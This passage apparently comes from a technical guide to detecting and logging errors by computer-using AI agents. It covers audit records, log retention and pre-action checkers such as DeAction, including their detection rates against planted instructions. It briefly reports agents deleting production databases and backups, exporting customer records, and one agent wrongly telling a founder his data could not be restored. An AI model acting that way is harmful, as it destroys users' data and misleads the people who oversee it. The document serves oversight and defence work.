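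A wrong bank account is harder to detect than an outage. An outage produces failed requests, which a program can count, so two minutes is a realistic allowance for detecting it, but a wrong bank account produces none. Measurements of automatic controls can obscure this difference. *AIR* (2026) tests an incident-response system on several agents, including a computer-using agent. It reports that checking for incidents took a small fraction of the running time, particularly for the computer-using agent, because that agent was slow. But the measurement starts when a rule is triggered, so it leaves out the time before that and any error that triggers no rule.

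### Stakes, reversibility and affordances

A department that has just deployed an agent may have no figures for *c* or *r*. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, published in September 2025 by authors from universities, companies and civil society, offers a framework that doesn't need them. It bases the strength of failure detection on three factors:

- Stakes are the seriousness of the possible consequences. They are high for an agent that handles financial data or could create legal liability, and low for one that schedules meetings.
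- Reversibility is how easily somebody can correct a failure. The framework lists payments, deletions and sent messages as irreversible.
- Affordances are what the agent's design enables it to do, such as choosing and combining tools, remembering earlier sessions or making long plans.

Stakes correspond roughly to *c* and *H*max, but they also cover harms that have no sensible price, such as injury to a patient. Reversibility corresponds to *U* and *J*, and here the formulas are more exact because they include time. The framework lists "Initiates financial transactions" as irreversible, but a bill is easy to cancel before the payment run, and the money is hard to recover afterwards. A department that relied on the label alone might require approval for every bill when a check each evening would be enough.

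The framework's most useful addition is affordances, which have no symbol in the formulas. An agent with a persistent memory may store the wrong bank account and use it again tomorrow, even if someone stops today's task. An agent that can move between programs may copy the account number from the ledger into an email. Both affordances can turn accumulating harm into compounding harm. According to the framework, failures also become subtler as affordances grow, so detection is likely to take longer. Computer-using agents tend to have broad affordances because every program they can open is a tool.

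The framework gives no times or thresholds, so a department can't use it to work out whether it has 15 minutes or eight hours. It is more useful for deciding which agents need attention first. Srikumar, its first-listed author, and Nguyen argue that engineering budgets now determine what companies monitor, which they compare to a hospital choosing which patients to monitor based on the price of the sensors. They want companies to watch an agent that checks loan applications more closely than one that summarises meetings. Companies could work out how much more closely by calculating a latency budget for each class of action.

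### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, an automated trading system at Knight Capital, an American brokerage, ran out of control for about 45 minutes and ultimately cost the firm more than $460 million. The system was conventional software with no AI model, and it acted far faster than any agent that clicks through screens. The case is useful because *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructs what the staff could have known and when. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

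A technician at Knight had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. The old code on that server no longer had a working count of the shares already traded, so it kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' orders. The system made about 4 million trades from 212 customer orders. The eventual loss averaged about $10 million per minute of trading. If Knight had been willing to lose $10 million, its latency budget would have been about one minute.

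Evidence of the fault existed before the losses began. From 8:01 that morning until the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of employees. The emails named the router and the error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, its staff generally didn't review them, and it had no procedure for monitoring them. The SEC concluded that such a procedure could have prevented the losses.

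Soon after the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in one of Knight's accounts. But the monitoring screen did not show the account's $2 million limit, lagged when trading was heavy, and could not stop the orders. Knight also had no procedure for responding to such an incident. Its engineers searched for the cause while the system kept trading, and in one attempted repair they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the faulty old code there too. Most of the 45 minutes therefore passed after staff had noticed the problem, and a faster alert at 9:30 would have helped little unless somebody had been ready to disconnect the system.

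### When the harm is instant

The gravest errors may leave no time to react, in which case faster detection would hardly help. In 60 of the 695 incidents that Wang, Zhu and colleagues studied, the failure was visible but nobody had a meaningful chance to stop it, and 54 of those 60 involved agents acting with high autonomy. A coding agent at the company PocketOS deleted the production database and its volume-level backups in about nine seconds. At a financial services firm, an agent exported 45,000 customer records, and the log entry appeared only after the data had left.

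Waghmare and Sufi's draft ratings of 536 tools for agents support the same conclusion. Of the 203 tools outside their safest class, they put 115 in the least reversible class. These ratings are judgements about tools, not counts of what agents do, and the tools do not work through the screen. But a company would be making a mistake if it gave its agent tools whose actions are this hard to reverse and relied on alerts.

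The same incident study recorded 152 cases in which an error affected later actions or people before anyone noticed it. Only 38 of these involved high autonomy, so the sceptic's point is stronger for agents that work alone than for AI systems in general. The categories overlap, and the incidents come from public collections of reported cases, so the counts don't measure how often either problem occurs in ordinary use.

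The sceptic's argument also considers only one error at a time. An organisation may run the same agent hundreds of times. If it runs *n* tasks a day, a share *p* of them go wrong in the same way, and each failure costs *c*, the expected harm after *T* days is

*H* = *npcT*

This is accumulating harm with a rate of *npc*, even though each failure does all its damage at once. For example, the AI agent that builds applications for the service Lovable wrote a login check that blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records. Finding the flaw in the first application could have protected users of the others, though not that application's own users.

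Detection also determines whether anyone acts while an error can still be undone. Replit's coding agent deleted a company founder's production database and told him that he could not restore it. According to Vanlightly, he tried anyway and recovered the data. PocketOS had fewer ways to recover its data because its agent had deleted the volume-level backups along with the database.

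## What to record from a graphical interface

An alert that arrives within the latency budget is of little use if the person who receives it can't find out what the agent did, and no single system holds all the evidence they need.

### Four places to record

An organisation can record an agent's work in the harness, the operating system or browser, the program the agent operates, and the identity system, which signs users in and controls which programs they may open.

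| Place | What it shows | What it misses | Could the agent alter it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Instruction, screenshots, actions, the model's stated reasons | The name of the element under a click, and changes that never appear on screen | Yes, if the files are on the computer it operates |
| Operating system or browser | Element names, files, running programs, network requests | Why the agent acted, and what an entry means to the business | Usually only with administrator rights |
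| Target program | Saved entries, often with old and new values and the account responsible | Reasons, abandoned attempts, and often who viewed what | It can change the data, but seldom the history |
| Identity system | Sign-ins, refusals and permissions | Nearly everything after sign-in | Only if its account can manage other accounts |

The harness is the most complete source of information about the agent's side of the work, because every instruction, screenshot and action passes through it. It provides much less information about the program. Cua's *Tracing API* documents the recorder in a toolkit for computer-using agents. Its sample event is a left click at x = 100, y = 200, with an empty result, no error and a "success" value of true. That value, like other harness acknowledgements, covers only the click itself. Cua takes its automatic screenshots after an action, so the "before" picture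 for a click may be the one taken after the previous action, which is out of date if a dialog box has opened since.

The model's stated reasoning also comes from the harness. The model generates this text along with the action, and it may not describe what caused the action. But if the text names one button and the click landed on another, the click was probably badly aimed.

The investigator needs the screen-reader labels, which the operating system can supply, to learn which button the click landed on. Liu and colleagues' tool also saves the possible targets it found on each screen and the one the agent selected. A developer can then tell whether the tool failed to find the right button, ranked it too low, or found it but pressed it the wrong way. Cua can save screen-reader labels too, but only if the developer turns that on.

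A browser can supply still more. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers a browser for agents that can record changes to the page's structure, clicks and form entries, error messages, and network requests with their responses, according to AWS's *Session Recording and Replay*. If the accounting program runs in a browser, the request that saves the bill will probably contain the supplier's name or number, which makes the request nearly as easy to check as a call to a programming interface. But AWS warns that session replay doesn't work in new browser windows that the automation code creates, and an investigator could mistake the resulting gap in the recording for a period when the agent did nothing.

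Only the accounting program can show what the company now has in its books. Its history should list the new bill with its supplier, amount and time, but it won't include the agent's reason for choosing that supplier. Programs differ in what they record, so before deployment somebody should enter a test bill, change it, delete it and open a supplier's bank details, then check which of these four actions appear in the history.

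The identity system's records show little about the Harlow bill except that a certain account signed in that morning. They are more useful when an agent has exceeded its authority, because they may show that the agent was refused access before it used a workaround.

### A complete record of one click

Here is a record of the click on "Save" that put the Harlow Packaging bill in the ledger, with invented values.

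| Field | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Task and step | AP-2317, step 9 | Which job was this part of, and what came before it? |
| Instruction and source | "Enter this invoice", with a copy of the Harlow Paper invoice | What did the clerk ask for? |
| Time | 7 September 2026, 10:02:24.3 (UTC+1) | When did it happen? |
| Agent | Account `agent-ap-01` | Which agent acted, and whose access should an administrator suspend? |
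| Acting for | The clerk, user `t.marsh` | Who can explain the instruction? |
| Screen before | Screenshot 8, taken at 10:02:23.9, sent to the model at half size | What did the model have to go on? |
| Action | Requested: left click at (612, 540). Executed: left click at (1224, 1080) | Did the harness do what the model asked? |
| Element | "Save" button, enabled, in the "New bill" window | What was under the click? |
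| Stated purpose | "Save the bill from Harlow Paper" | What was the click meant to achieve? |
| Permission | Standing rule for bills up to £2,000, with no individual approval | Who or what allowed it? |
| Screen after | Screenshot 9, form closed | Did the program respond? |
| Resulting change | Bill 4471 created for Harlow Packaging, £1,240.00 | What does somebody have to undo? |
| Versions | Model, harness and instructions, each with its version number | Which other tasks may contain the same error? |

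An investigator can find the mistake by comparing the stated purpose, which contains "Harlow Paper", with the resulting change, which contains "Harlow Packaging". A short program could make the same comparison for every bill. If the model had misread the invoice and put Harlow Packaging in its stated purpose too, the program would miss the error and the investigator would need the copy of the invoice.

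Once somebody has found one error, the version numbers help to find others with the same cause. Suppose a new version of the instructions tells the agent to pick the first supplier in the list. The investigator can search for every bill the agent entered under that version instead of waiting for each supplier to complain. Without the version number, the investigator would have to check every bill the agent has ever entered.

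The resulting change is the hardest field to fill, because the harness can't read the ledger directly. If the accounting program can export its history, another program can read the new entries after each task and attach them to the record. With old software that exports nothing, the harness may have to reopen the saved bill and take another screenshot.

AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* recommends a shorter list for agents in general: a timestamp, identifiers for the trace, agent and session, the type of operation, the reason for the decision, and the outcome. That may be enough for an agent that names the supplier in every call. For an agent that clicks, the list omits the element clicked, the two screenshots and the person the agent acts for. But AWS is right to warn against logging only errors, since such a log would have been empty for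 the Harlow bill.

### Matching records from different systems

A shared identifier is the simplest way to connect the ledger entry with the click. The harness can create a task number, such as AP-2317, and put it in every event it records. Many accounting programs have a reference or memo box where the agent can type the same number. If the number isn't in the ledger, the investigator has to match entries by account and time.

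Matching records by time works only if the harness's clock and the ledger's clock agree. Suppose the agent enters a bill every three minutes and the ledger's clock is four minutes fast. A bill that the agent saves at 10:02 appears in the ledger at 10:06, and the closest click in the harness's log is the one that saved the next bill at 10:05. Every bill will then be matched to the wrong invoice. A four-minute error would also badly distort a measured detection latency if the budget is only 15 minutes. Regularly setting both clocks from a common time server can prevent this, and the record should include the time zone.

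Sequence numbers can also give the wrong order of events. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, numbers each event and gives all the events from one user request a shared identifier. But Anthropic explains that the numbering restarts if a session stops and resumes, so a later event can have a lower number than an earlier one. An investigator who sorted by number alone might see the agent save a bill before choosing the supplier. Anthropic advises sorting by time and using the numbers only to order events with the same timestamp.

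Sharing the clerk's account is a more serious problem. It puts the clerk's name on the agent's entries, lets the agent do whatever the clerk can do, and prevents an administrator from suspending the agent without also locking out the clerk. A single account for all the company's agents would fix only part of this, because the ledger still wouldn't show which agent had acted. It is better to give each agent its own account with only the permissions it needs, though this may mean paying for extra user licences. The harness should then use a separate field to record who gave the instruction, since the agent's account can't show that.

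Even with separate accounts, the agent may use several identities during one task. Microsoft logs the user context of each action, the login on the machine, and the credentials the agent used for websites and other resources. An investigator might find that the agent worked under its own Windows login but signed in to the ledger with the clerk's password, so the ledger would again show the clerk's name.

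An organisation that runs agents from several vendors also has to handle different names for the same field. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for collecting logs, metrics and traces from different programs, and its contributors are working on common names for what agents do. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has the status "Development", so the names can still change. The database company Greptime (2026) lists the changes between versions 1.37 and 1.41. In version 1.37, for example, `gen_ai.provider.name` replaced `gen_ai.system`. An alert that still searched for the old name would find nothing after the upgrade, and staff could mistake the lack of alerts for a lack of problems.

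The OpenTelemetry conventions were still in development in August 2026, according to TrueFoundry, a company that sells software for running AI systems. They already cover starting an agent, planning and calling a tool. Greptime's list of additions includes no field for the element an agent clicked or for the screen before and after. An organisation can reasonably use OpenTelemetry to transport its records today, but it will probably have to define those fields itself. It should also note which version of the conventions each record follows.

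### Protecting the records from the agent

An agent can destroy its own records without trying to hide anything. In one example, Cua saves a trace in `/tmp`, the usual folder for temporary files. If a harness saved a trace there on the computer the agent operates, and a user asked the agent to free disk space, it might delete the trace along with the other files.

The harness should send each event to another system as soon as it occurs, through an account that can add entries but can't change or delete them. For records that an organisation may have to show a regulator, AWS recommends storage with a retention lock, which prevents anyone from altering a file until a set date. OpenAI exports compliance data from ChatGPT Enterprise as log files that can't be changed. Each file covers a fixed period and is available after a delay of minutes.

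Another method is to include in each entry a short code computed from the entry before it. If somebody removes or edits an entry, the codes after it no longer match. Someone who can rewrite the whole log could also recompute the codes, so the organisation should regularly copy the latest code to a separate place. Neither method corrects an entry that was wrong when it was written, such as coordinates that the harness logged at the wrong scale.

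### What current products record

Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a service for building agents, records computer use in two places. The agent's transcript contains a step-by-step log with the model's reasoning messages and a screenshot for each action. More detailed logs go to Dataverse, Microsoft's business database, unless an administrator turns this off.

For each run, the detailed logs provide a session replay, a series of screenshots that a reviewer can step through. They also list the type, coordinates and time of each action, and the websites and desktop programs the agent opened. A summary shows the instruction, inputs, duration, number of actions and number of escalations to a person. A reviewer can also export the session. Microsoft's list of fields doesn't include the name of the element clicked or the resulting change in the program, so for the Harlow bill, a reviewer would have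 to read "Harlow Packaging" off a screenshot.

Administrators can choose among three levels of detail. "All data" is the default, "Data without screenshots" omits the screenshots, and "Minimal" currently does the same as "Data without screenshots". These settings don't affect the transcript, which keeps its screenshots. An administrator who chose "Minimal" to protect customers' privacy would still have screenshots of customers' records in the transcripts.

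Dataverse keeps the detailed logs for seven days by default, possibly because Dataverse storage counts against the customer's capacity. Administrators can extend this to 33,554,432 minutes (about 64 years) or keep the logs indefinitely. They can also send audit logs of computer-use runs to Purview, Microsoft's compliance service, where the runs appear as "CUAOperation".

Cowork records much less by default. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* explains that Cowork exports no events until an administrator specifies where to send them. Even then, current versions omit the text of prompts and responses, and tool inputs, unless the organisation sets a policy on each device. The default events would show that the agent used a tool, whether the call succeeded and how long it took, but not which supplier the agent entered. They also show whether a person approved or rejected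 each action or an existing permission allowed it, which few investigators could work out from screenshots.

Enterprise customers can also retrieve whole sessions through Anthropic's Compliance API, an interface for audits and legal searches. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes this as a beta feature and says the interface previously covered only chats. The sessions contain prompts, responses and tool activity as text, along with the user's verified identity. A customer that also needs screenshots should run a trial task to check whether the sessions include them.

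AWS's browser recording is also optional. The customer has to create a browser with recording enabled and provide the storage, which at least keeps the files under the customer's control. AWS says in one place that the recording is uploaded when the session ends, and in another that it is uploaded in chunks during the session. A customer that wants alerts during a task should test which is correct, because a recording uploaded at the end would arrive too late.

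The largest gap is in OpenAI's Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent. *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise*, an undated OpenAI help page, states that Atlas sends nothing to OpenAI's compliance interface and doesn't connect to the systems that security teams use to search logs from many programs. The customer's retention rules may not cover the agent's activity either. OpenAI calls the business version a beta and advises customers not to use it with confidential or production data. But customers on the Business plan get Atlas by default, so an employee could start using the agent before anybody has checked what it records.

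An organisation can't fill a gap in its records later. Anthropic advises administrators to turn recording on before they give anyone access, because some session transcripts exist only if the Compliance API was already on when the session took place.

### Screenshots, passwords and storage

Screenshots take up far more space than text, but storage is seldom the best reason to discard them. If an agent takes 20 half-megabyte screenshots per task, about one for each action in an average OSWorld run, 1,000 tasks a day produce 10 gigabytes. That is 70 gigabytes in a week and about 1.8 terabytes in six months, which fits on one ordinary hard disk. At two kilobytes per action, the text for the same tasks would take up about 15 gigabytes a year.

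Privacy is a stronger reason not to keep every screenshot. A screenshot contains whatever was on the screen, including records the agent didn't need and messages that happened to pop up. An agent that looks up one employee's address may capture the salaries of everyone else on the page. Keeping every screenshot creates a second copy of any sensitive data shown, and people who can read the log may not be authorised to see the payroll.

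A password box normally displays dots, so a screenshot of it is fairly safe, but a log of keystrokes contains the password. Cua records only the length of the clipboard's contents but does record typed text. Its recommended privacy settings turn off screenshots but keep the action log, which could still include a password. It would be safer for the harness to fill in passwords from a protected store and log only the credential's name, so that the model never handles the password.

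There are three main ways to limit what the organisation keeps:

- Full capture stores every screenshot. It helps with questions nobody foresaw, such as whether a web page the agent visited ten steps earlier contained planted instructions, but it exposes the most personal data.
- Redaction removes sensitive details before storage. It keeps a picture of every step, but software has to find the details in an image, where it can overlook some and cover others that an investigator needs.
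- Selective capture keeps screenshots only around consequential actions, such as saving, sending, deleting or paying. It stores the least, but somebody has to decide in advance which actions are consequential.

Redaction has to come before storage. AWS considers this the only reliable time to redact, because anyone who later opens an unredacted log can see the data. A retention lock makes this even more important, since nobody can remove a password from a locked file. Redaction can also hide an agent's error. If the software covers every bank account number, an investigator can't see that the agent typed the wrong one. Replacing each number with a unique code that stays the same wherever the number appears would let the investigator see that the account numbers on the invoice and the bill differ without learning either one.

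Selective capture would have been enough for the Harlow bill, because a screenshot taken just before "Save" would show the wrong supplier in the form. It would be less reliable for a click that the harness wrongly classifies as harmless, such as accepting a default that shares a document with everyone. A sensible compromise is to keep the text record of every step, store all the screenshots for a short time under strict access rules, and then delete those that aren't near a consequential action. An investigator may need the screenshot even if an automatic checker reads only a summary of it, because nobody can reconstruct the image from the summary.

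### How long to keep the records

The EU AI Act sets minimum recording requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends mostly on its purpose. An agent that screens job applications would probably count, while one that enters supplier invoices probably wouldn't.

Three articles deal with logs. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The provider, which is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must meet this requirement. The logs have to help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and monitor it in use. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

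Article 26(6) requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Other laws, particularly data-protection law, can change that period. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial regulation already requires. If a company used Copilot Studio for a high-risk purpose and controlled the logs in Dataverse, the seven-day default would be far too short.

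The Act doesn't specify what data those logs should contain, according to the appliedAI Institute, which publishes advice on complying with it. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* lists the minimum for those systems: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The Act leaves open whether a computer-using agent's log has to include screenshots, so a list of coordinates might count as a log of events while being nearly useless to an investigator.

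These logging duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III to the Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring. An amending law moved that date to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in products that already fall under the EU safety laws in Annex I, the date is 2 August 2028. The amending text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, exempts most systems already in use by the relevant date unless their design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The amendments didn't change the logging duties.

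Legal requirements aside, an organisation should keep its records for at least as long as an error can take to surface, plus the time it needs to investigate. The clerk discovered the Harlow bill after three days, when a seven-day log would still have been available. That log would have been gone if Harlow Paper's statement had come at the end of the month, or in the Medicare portal case, where nobody found the incident for 55 days. An auditor who examines January's bills in March of the following year may find an error after 14 months, when even a six-month log would have been deleted.

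AWS suggests keeping the detailed logs that developers use to fix faults for 7 to 14 days, records for investigating incidents for 30 to 90 days, and compliance records for one to seven years. The Medicare case would have needed more than 30 days of logs, but 90 would have been enough. The accounts department could keep screenshots for 90 days and the text record until the auditors have finished. The department also needs a way to suspend deletion as soon as somebody suspects an error, because an investigation that begins on day 85 may take longer than five days.

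Short log retention also lowers the measured average detection latency, which already omits errors that nobody notices. If the system deletes the record of when a wrong action occurred before anyone notices the error, the detection time can't be calculated, and the average loses one of its slowest cases.

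## Checking an action before it is carried out

Records help an investigator only after the agent has acted. If the agent emails the staff payroll to a supplier, the harm is immediate and cannot be undone, so only a check before the email is sent can reduce it. The harness holds the proposed action while a program or a person checks it. The harness then carries out the action, sends it back to the agent or stops the task.

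### What a check has to go on

An automatic check usually receives the user's instruction, the history of the task, the current screenshot and the proposed action. For the Harlow bill, these would be "Enter this invoice", a record of the first eight steps, a screenshot of the completed form, and a left click at (612, 540). The check must determine that those coordinates fall on "Save", that saving will create a bill, and that the bill will go to whichever supplier the form shows. A mistake about any of these can lead to the wrong verdict. Ning and colleagues describe a checker that approved a toolbar click because it predicted that the click would change the text's alignment, as the user wanted. The click would actually have opened the Print dialog.

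The check also needs the invoice, or at least a history that mentions Harlow Paper. Otherwise, clicking "Save" on a completed form looks like the obvious next step.

### How DeAction works

DeAction is the detector that Ning and colleagues built to judge intent case by case. It doesn't need access to the agent's model or its stated reasoning, so it can work with a closed model as long as the harness can hold each action. The process has four parts:

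1. In the fast check, a language model decides whether the action is an obvious step in the task and gives a one-sentence reason. Opening the email program in order to send an email would pass. The fast check can't reject an action, and sends anything doubtful on for full analysis.
2. In the full analysis, a model looks for planted instructions on the screen, works out what the click or keystroke does there, predicts the result, and decides whether that result fits the user's request.
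3. If the action fails, DeAction sends this analysis to the agent, which proposes another action for checking. In live tests, the researchers allowed up to three rounds of correction.
4. After the harness carries out an action, a model compares the screens before and after it and writes a short summary of what changed. These summaries become the history for later checks. DeAction writes them while the agent carries on working, so they add no delay.

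The researchers do not say what should happen when the agent runs out of attempts. In an accounts department, it would be sensible for the agent to stop and call the clerk, since its last proposed action still failed the check.

### How many wrong actions it catches

MisActBench, the test set, contains 2,264 labelled actions from 558 trajectories. Annotators labelled 1,000 of these as wrong: 562 followed malicious instructions, 210 caused unintended harm and 228 were irrelevant to the task. The malicious cases came from existing security benchmarks, and the team kept only runs in which the attack succeeded.

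For the synthesised mistakes, the team gave a language model 13 kinds of detour to choose from, such as deleting a file or changing its permissions. They then replayed each altered run from the beginning, so that later screenshots showed the consequences, and checked by hand that the run still made sense.

Ning and colleagues compared DeAction with two earlier methods, which they had to adapt for screenshots. Task Shield splits the task and the action into small instructions and compares them. InferAct infers the agent's apparent task from its behaviour and compares that task with the request. Each cell below gives precision, then recall.

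| Model doing the checking | Task Shield | InferAct | DeAction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 50.6%, 69.0% | 47.1%, 89.0% | 80.1%, 63.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.5%, 75.8% | 48.4%, 96.0% | 88.2%, 74.0% |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 51.4%, 88.8% | 51.4%, 87.3% | 73.4%, 86.4% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 61.3%, 73.6% | 56.0%, 70.1% | 89.9%, 76.8% |

InferAct with Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 96% recall on this test set but only 48% precision. Because 44% of the actions in the set are wrong, flagging every action would give 100% recall and 44% precision. InferAct's high recall is therefore weak evidence that it can tell wrong actions from correct ones.

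DeAction's precision would also be far lower in ordinary work. Its best result corresponds to catching 768 of the 1,000 wrong actions and flagging about 86 of the 1,264 sound ones, a false-alarm rate of 6.8%. If only one action in 100 were wrong, the same rates would produce about 77 correct flags and 676 false ones in every 10,000 actions, so roughly one flag in ten would be correct.

DeAction was also weaker on the agent's own errors than on attacks. It caught about 90% of the actions that followed malicious instructions, 74% of those that did unintended harm and 68% of the irrelevant ones. Weighted by the number of actions in each category, these rates average 81%, which matches none of the four models' overall results, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact figures. Among the agent's own errors, DeAction caught 72.5% of those prompted in synthesised runs and 66.5% of those that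 occurred unprompted. The lower figure is probably the better guide for an accounts department, though few of the unprompted errors were harmful.

### Whether catching them prevents harm

DeAction flagged 16% of steps in live runs on OSWorld where nobody was attacking the agent. Across these runs and others with planted instructions, the agent revised 78% of its flagged actions into something DeAction accepted. This doesn't show that the original actions were wrong or the revisions right, because DeAction judged both.

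The corrections did little to reduce the agents' success rates on OSWorld. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell from 42.9% to 40.7%, OpenAI's agent improved from 26.0% to 30.7%, and the open model OpenCUA-72B stayed at about 39%. In tests with planted instructions, DeAction cut the attack success rate from 32–60%, depending on the agent, to 2–6%. But OSWorld's scripts test whether the agent finished the task, so the OSWorld runs can't show whether DeAction stopped agents from causing harmful side effects by mistake.

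In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) tested whether checking an agent's actions before they are carried out makes it safer. They took 40 OSWorld tasks that their agent could already complete and made 45 versions with a hazard, such as an extra file that a convenient shortcut would overwrite. The instructions stayed the same, and each version could still be completed safely. Without a check, the agent completed 28 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With the best check they tried, it completed 28 safely and 15 unsafely, a difference that could easily be chance.

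In a separate test, the same check classified 79.9% of 324 single actions correctly, although it did much worse on the actions taken from the hazardous tasks. Good results on single actions are therefore weak evidence that a check will prevent damage over a whole task. The hazards depended on the state of the computer, and a click that overwrites an important file can look the same as one that overwrites a worthless copy.

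### Time, money and history

DeAction's two stages trade accuracy against speed. Ning and colleagues measured this on 566 of the labelled actions:

| Stages used | Precision | Recall | Seconds per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check only | 70.6% | 86.7% | 4.2 |
| Full analysis only | 85.8% | 75.1% | 13.1 |
| Fast check, then full analysis if needed | 85.4% | 75.1% | 11.3 |

Used alone, the fast check has the highest recall because every doubt counts as a flag. Combining the stages saves less than two seconds on this test set because so many of its actions are wrong, but it saves more in live use, where the fast check approved 45% of actions in about three seconds each. Checking took 7.2 of the 28.1 seconds in an average live step, which adds more than two minutes to a task of 19 actions.

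The full version cost about one US cent per action. Using a smaller model for the fast check and the summaries cut this to under 0.4 cents without noticeably worsening detection. Using the smaller model for the full analysis was not worth the saving, because recall fell from 75% to 66%.

The form of the history affects both accuracy and speed. A list of past actions alone gave the worst results, as one would expect from a list made up mostly of coordinates. Adding the old screenshots improved detection, but written summaries improved it more and took less time, about 11 seconds per action compared with 18. Each summary used about 41 tokens (the word fragments that models process), compared with more than 1,000 for a screenshot. But a summary can be wrong. If it records that the agent selected Harlow Paper when the screen showed Harlow Packaging, every later check will start from a false history.

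### When the screen changes before the click

The agent chooses its action from a screenshot, but the click lands on the live screen. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured the time between the screenshot and the click on ten OSWorld tasks. The delay averaged 6.5 seconds and ranged from 3.2 to 13.2 seconds.

This gap could have caused the Harlow error without any mistake by the model. Suppose the supplier list is alphabetical, with Harlow Packaging first and Harlow Paper second. While the agent is choosing, a colleague adds Harlow Office and the list refreshes. Every name moves down one row, and the click meant for Harlow Paper selects Harlow Packaging.

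A slow check makes such accidents more likely. DeAction would add seven seconds between the screenshot and the click, roughly doubling the gap that Xu measured. The harness therefore needs a second, much faster test just before it clicks that checks whether the screen still matches the screenshot DeAction checked.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, built such a check for web browsers. They first tried ten open-source agents on pages that changed while the agent was deciding what to do, and all ten made mistakes. Agents that clicked at coordinates hit whatever had moved under the pointer. Agents that selected page elements directly mostly avoided this problem, but still bought a ticket after its price had risen from $500 to $700, above the user's $600 limit.

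The check uses two built-in browser functions to record changes in the page's content and layout from the moment the agent looks at it. Just before clicking, the harness reads this record. If anything relevant has changed, it cancels the action and alerts the user. This adds less than 0.05 seconds per step and leaves about 0.13 seconds in which a change could go unnoticed. Over ten runs of each of 14 test cases, an OpenAI sample agent failed in all the cases without the protection and in none with it. Warning the agent in its prompt to watch for changes made no difference.

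Those cases all involved changes that mattered, so they don't show how often the test would stop an agent needlessly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a refreshed advertisement can trigger it. An accounting page with a clock or a live bank balance might do the same.

### Which changes matter

An action can still be correct after the screen has changed. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* using database operations, where they could control exactly what changed between the agent's reading and its writing. For example, an audit note and a failed validation both change a record, but only the failed validation makes it wrong to publish the data.

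Researchers compared three tests for blocking unsafe actions, using 1,600 cases in which the only change to the system was harmless. The first test blocked the action if anything in the system had changed, so it blocked all 1,600. The second blocked the action only if the record itself had a new version number, and it blocked 80%. The third checked only the conditions that made the action safe, such as a valid approval, and blocked none. All three tests blocked every harmful write that broke one of the conditions the researchers had listed.

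But the third test depends on a complete list. When the researchers added five hazards that the list didn't cover, the third test let all five through. The first two tests stopped three of them and missed the other two, in which the change was in a different table.

For the Harlow bill, the conditions might be that the supplier and amount on the form match the invoice, and that the ledger doesn't already contain the invoice number. The harness can test the first condition by rereading the form just before it clicks "Save". It has to search the ledger to test the second, because nothing on the form shows that a bill is a duplicate.

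Zheng and colleagues also found that the explanation for a refusal affects what the agent does next. They blocked actions that had become unsafe and gave four small open models different messages. When the message gave only a new version number and a possibly outdated copy of the record, the models tried the unsafe action again 48% of the time. That fell to 1.6% when the message gave the condition that had failed and the current value. This supports DeAction's practice of returning an explanation, and suggests that "Blocked: the form shows Harlow Packaging but the invoice is from Harlow Paper" should work better than "Blocked".

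Screen agents can also use a small model to watch for relevant changes. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes NightWatch, which monitors the screen at ten frames a second. Its model checks fixed conditions, such as whether a dialog has appeared or whether the button the agent needs is still visible, and simple rules determine how NightWatch responds. It can cancel the agent's reasoning and restart it with a new screenshot, discard a click whose target has moved, or notify the agent that the screen has stopped changing and is ready to read.

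On 100 OSWorld tasks, NightWatch reduced the share of steps with an outdated action from 17.4% to 8.3%. The agent's success rate stayed about the same, and it spent a third less time on everything other than reasoning, mostly because it no longer waited through fixed pauses. On 49 web tasks with pages that change by themselves, the success rate of the larger of two agents rose from 39.5% to 44.2%, a gain no bigger than the variation between runs. The smaller agent did not improve.

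Su and colleagues also tried their own version of Xu's proposed test, which compares pixels just before a click. Xu had reported no false alarms in 180 simulated attacks. On the changing web pages, however, the larger agent succeeded 33.3% of the time with the test and 39.5% without it, because a pixel comparison can't distinguish a harmless refresh from a change that makes the click wrong. A department whose programs seldom change by themselves could use the simple comparison, but one that works with live pages needs a test that checks the target and its meaning. Even NightWatch can't help if the screen changes faster than the agent can reason, since every decision is out of date by the time the agent makes it.

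### Asking a person to confirm

The harness can also pause and ask a person to approve the action. InferAct is designed to get human feedback when it flags an action, though Ning and colleagues replaced the person with a model for their comparison. People who face too many prompts tend to approve them without reading, so the organisation has to choose which actions need a person's approval.

Reversibility is the best basis for that choice, and it depends on the circumstances as well as the type of action:

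| Proposed action | Can the company undo it? | Check beforehand |
|---|---|---|
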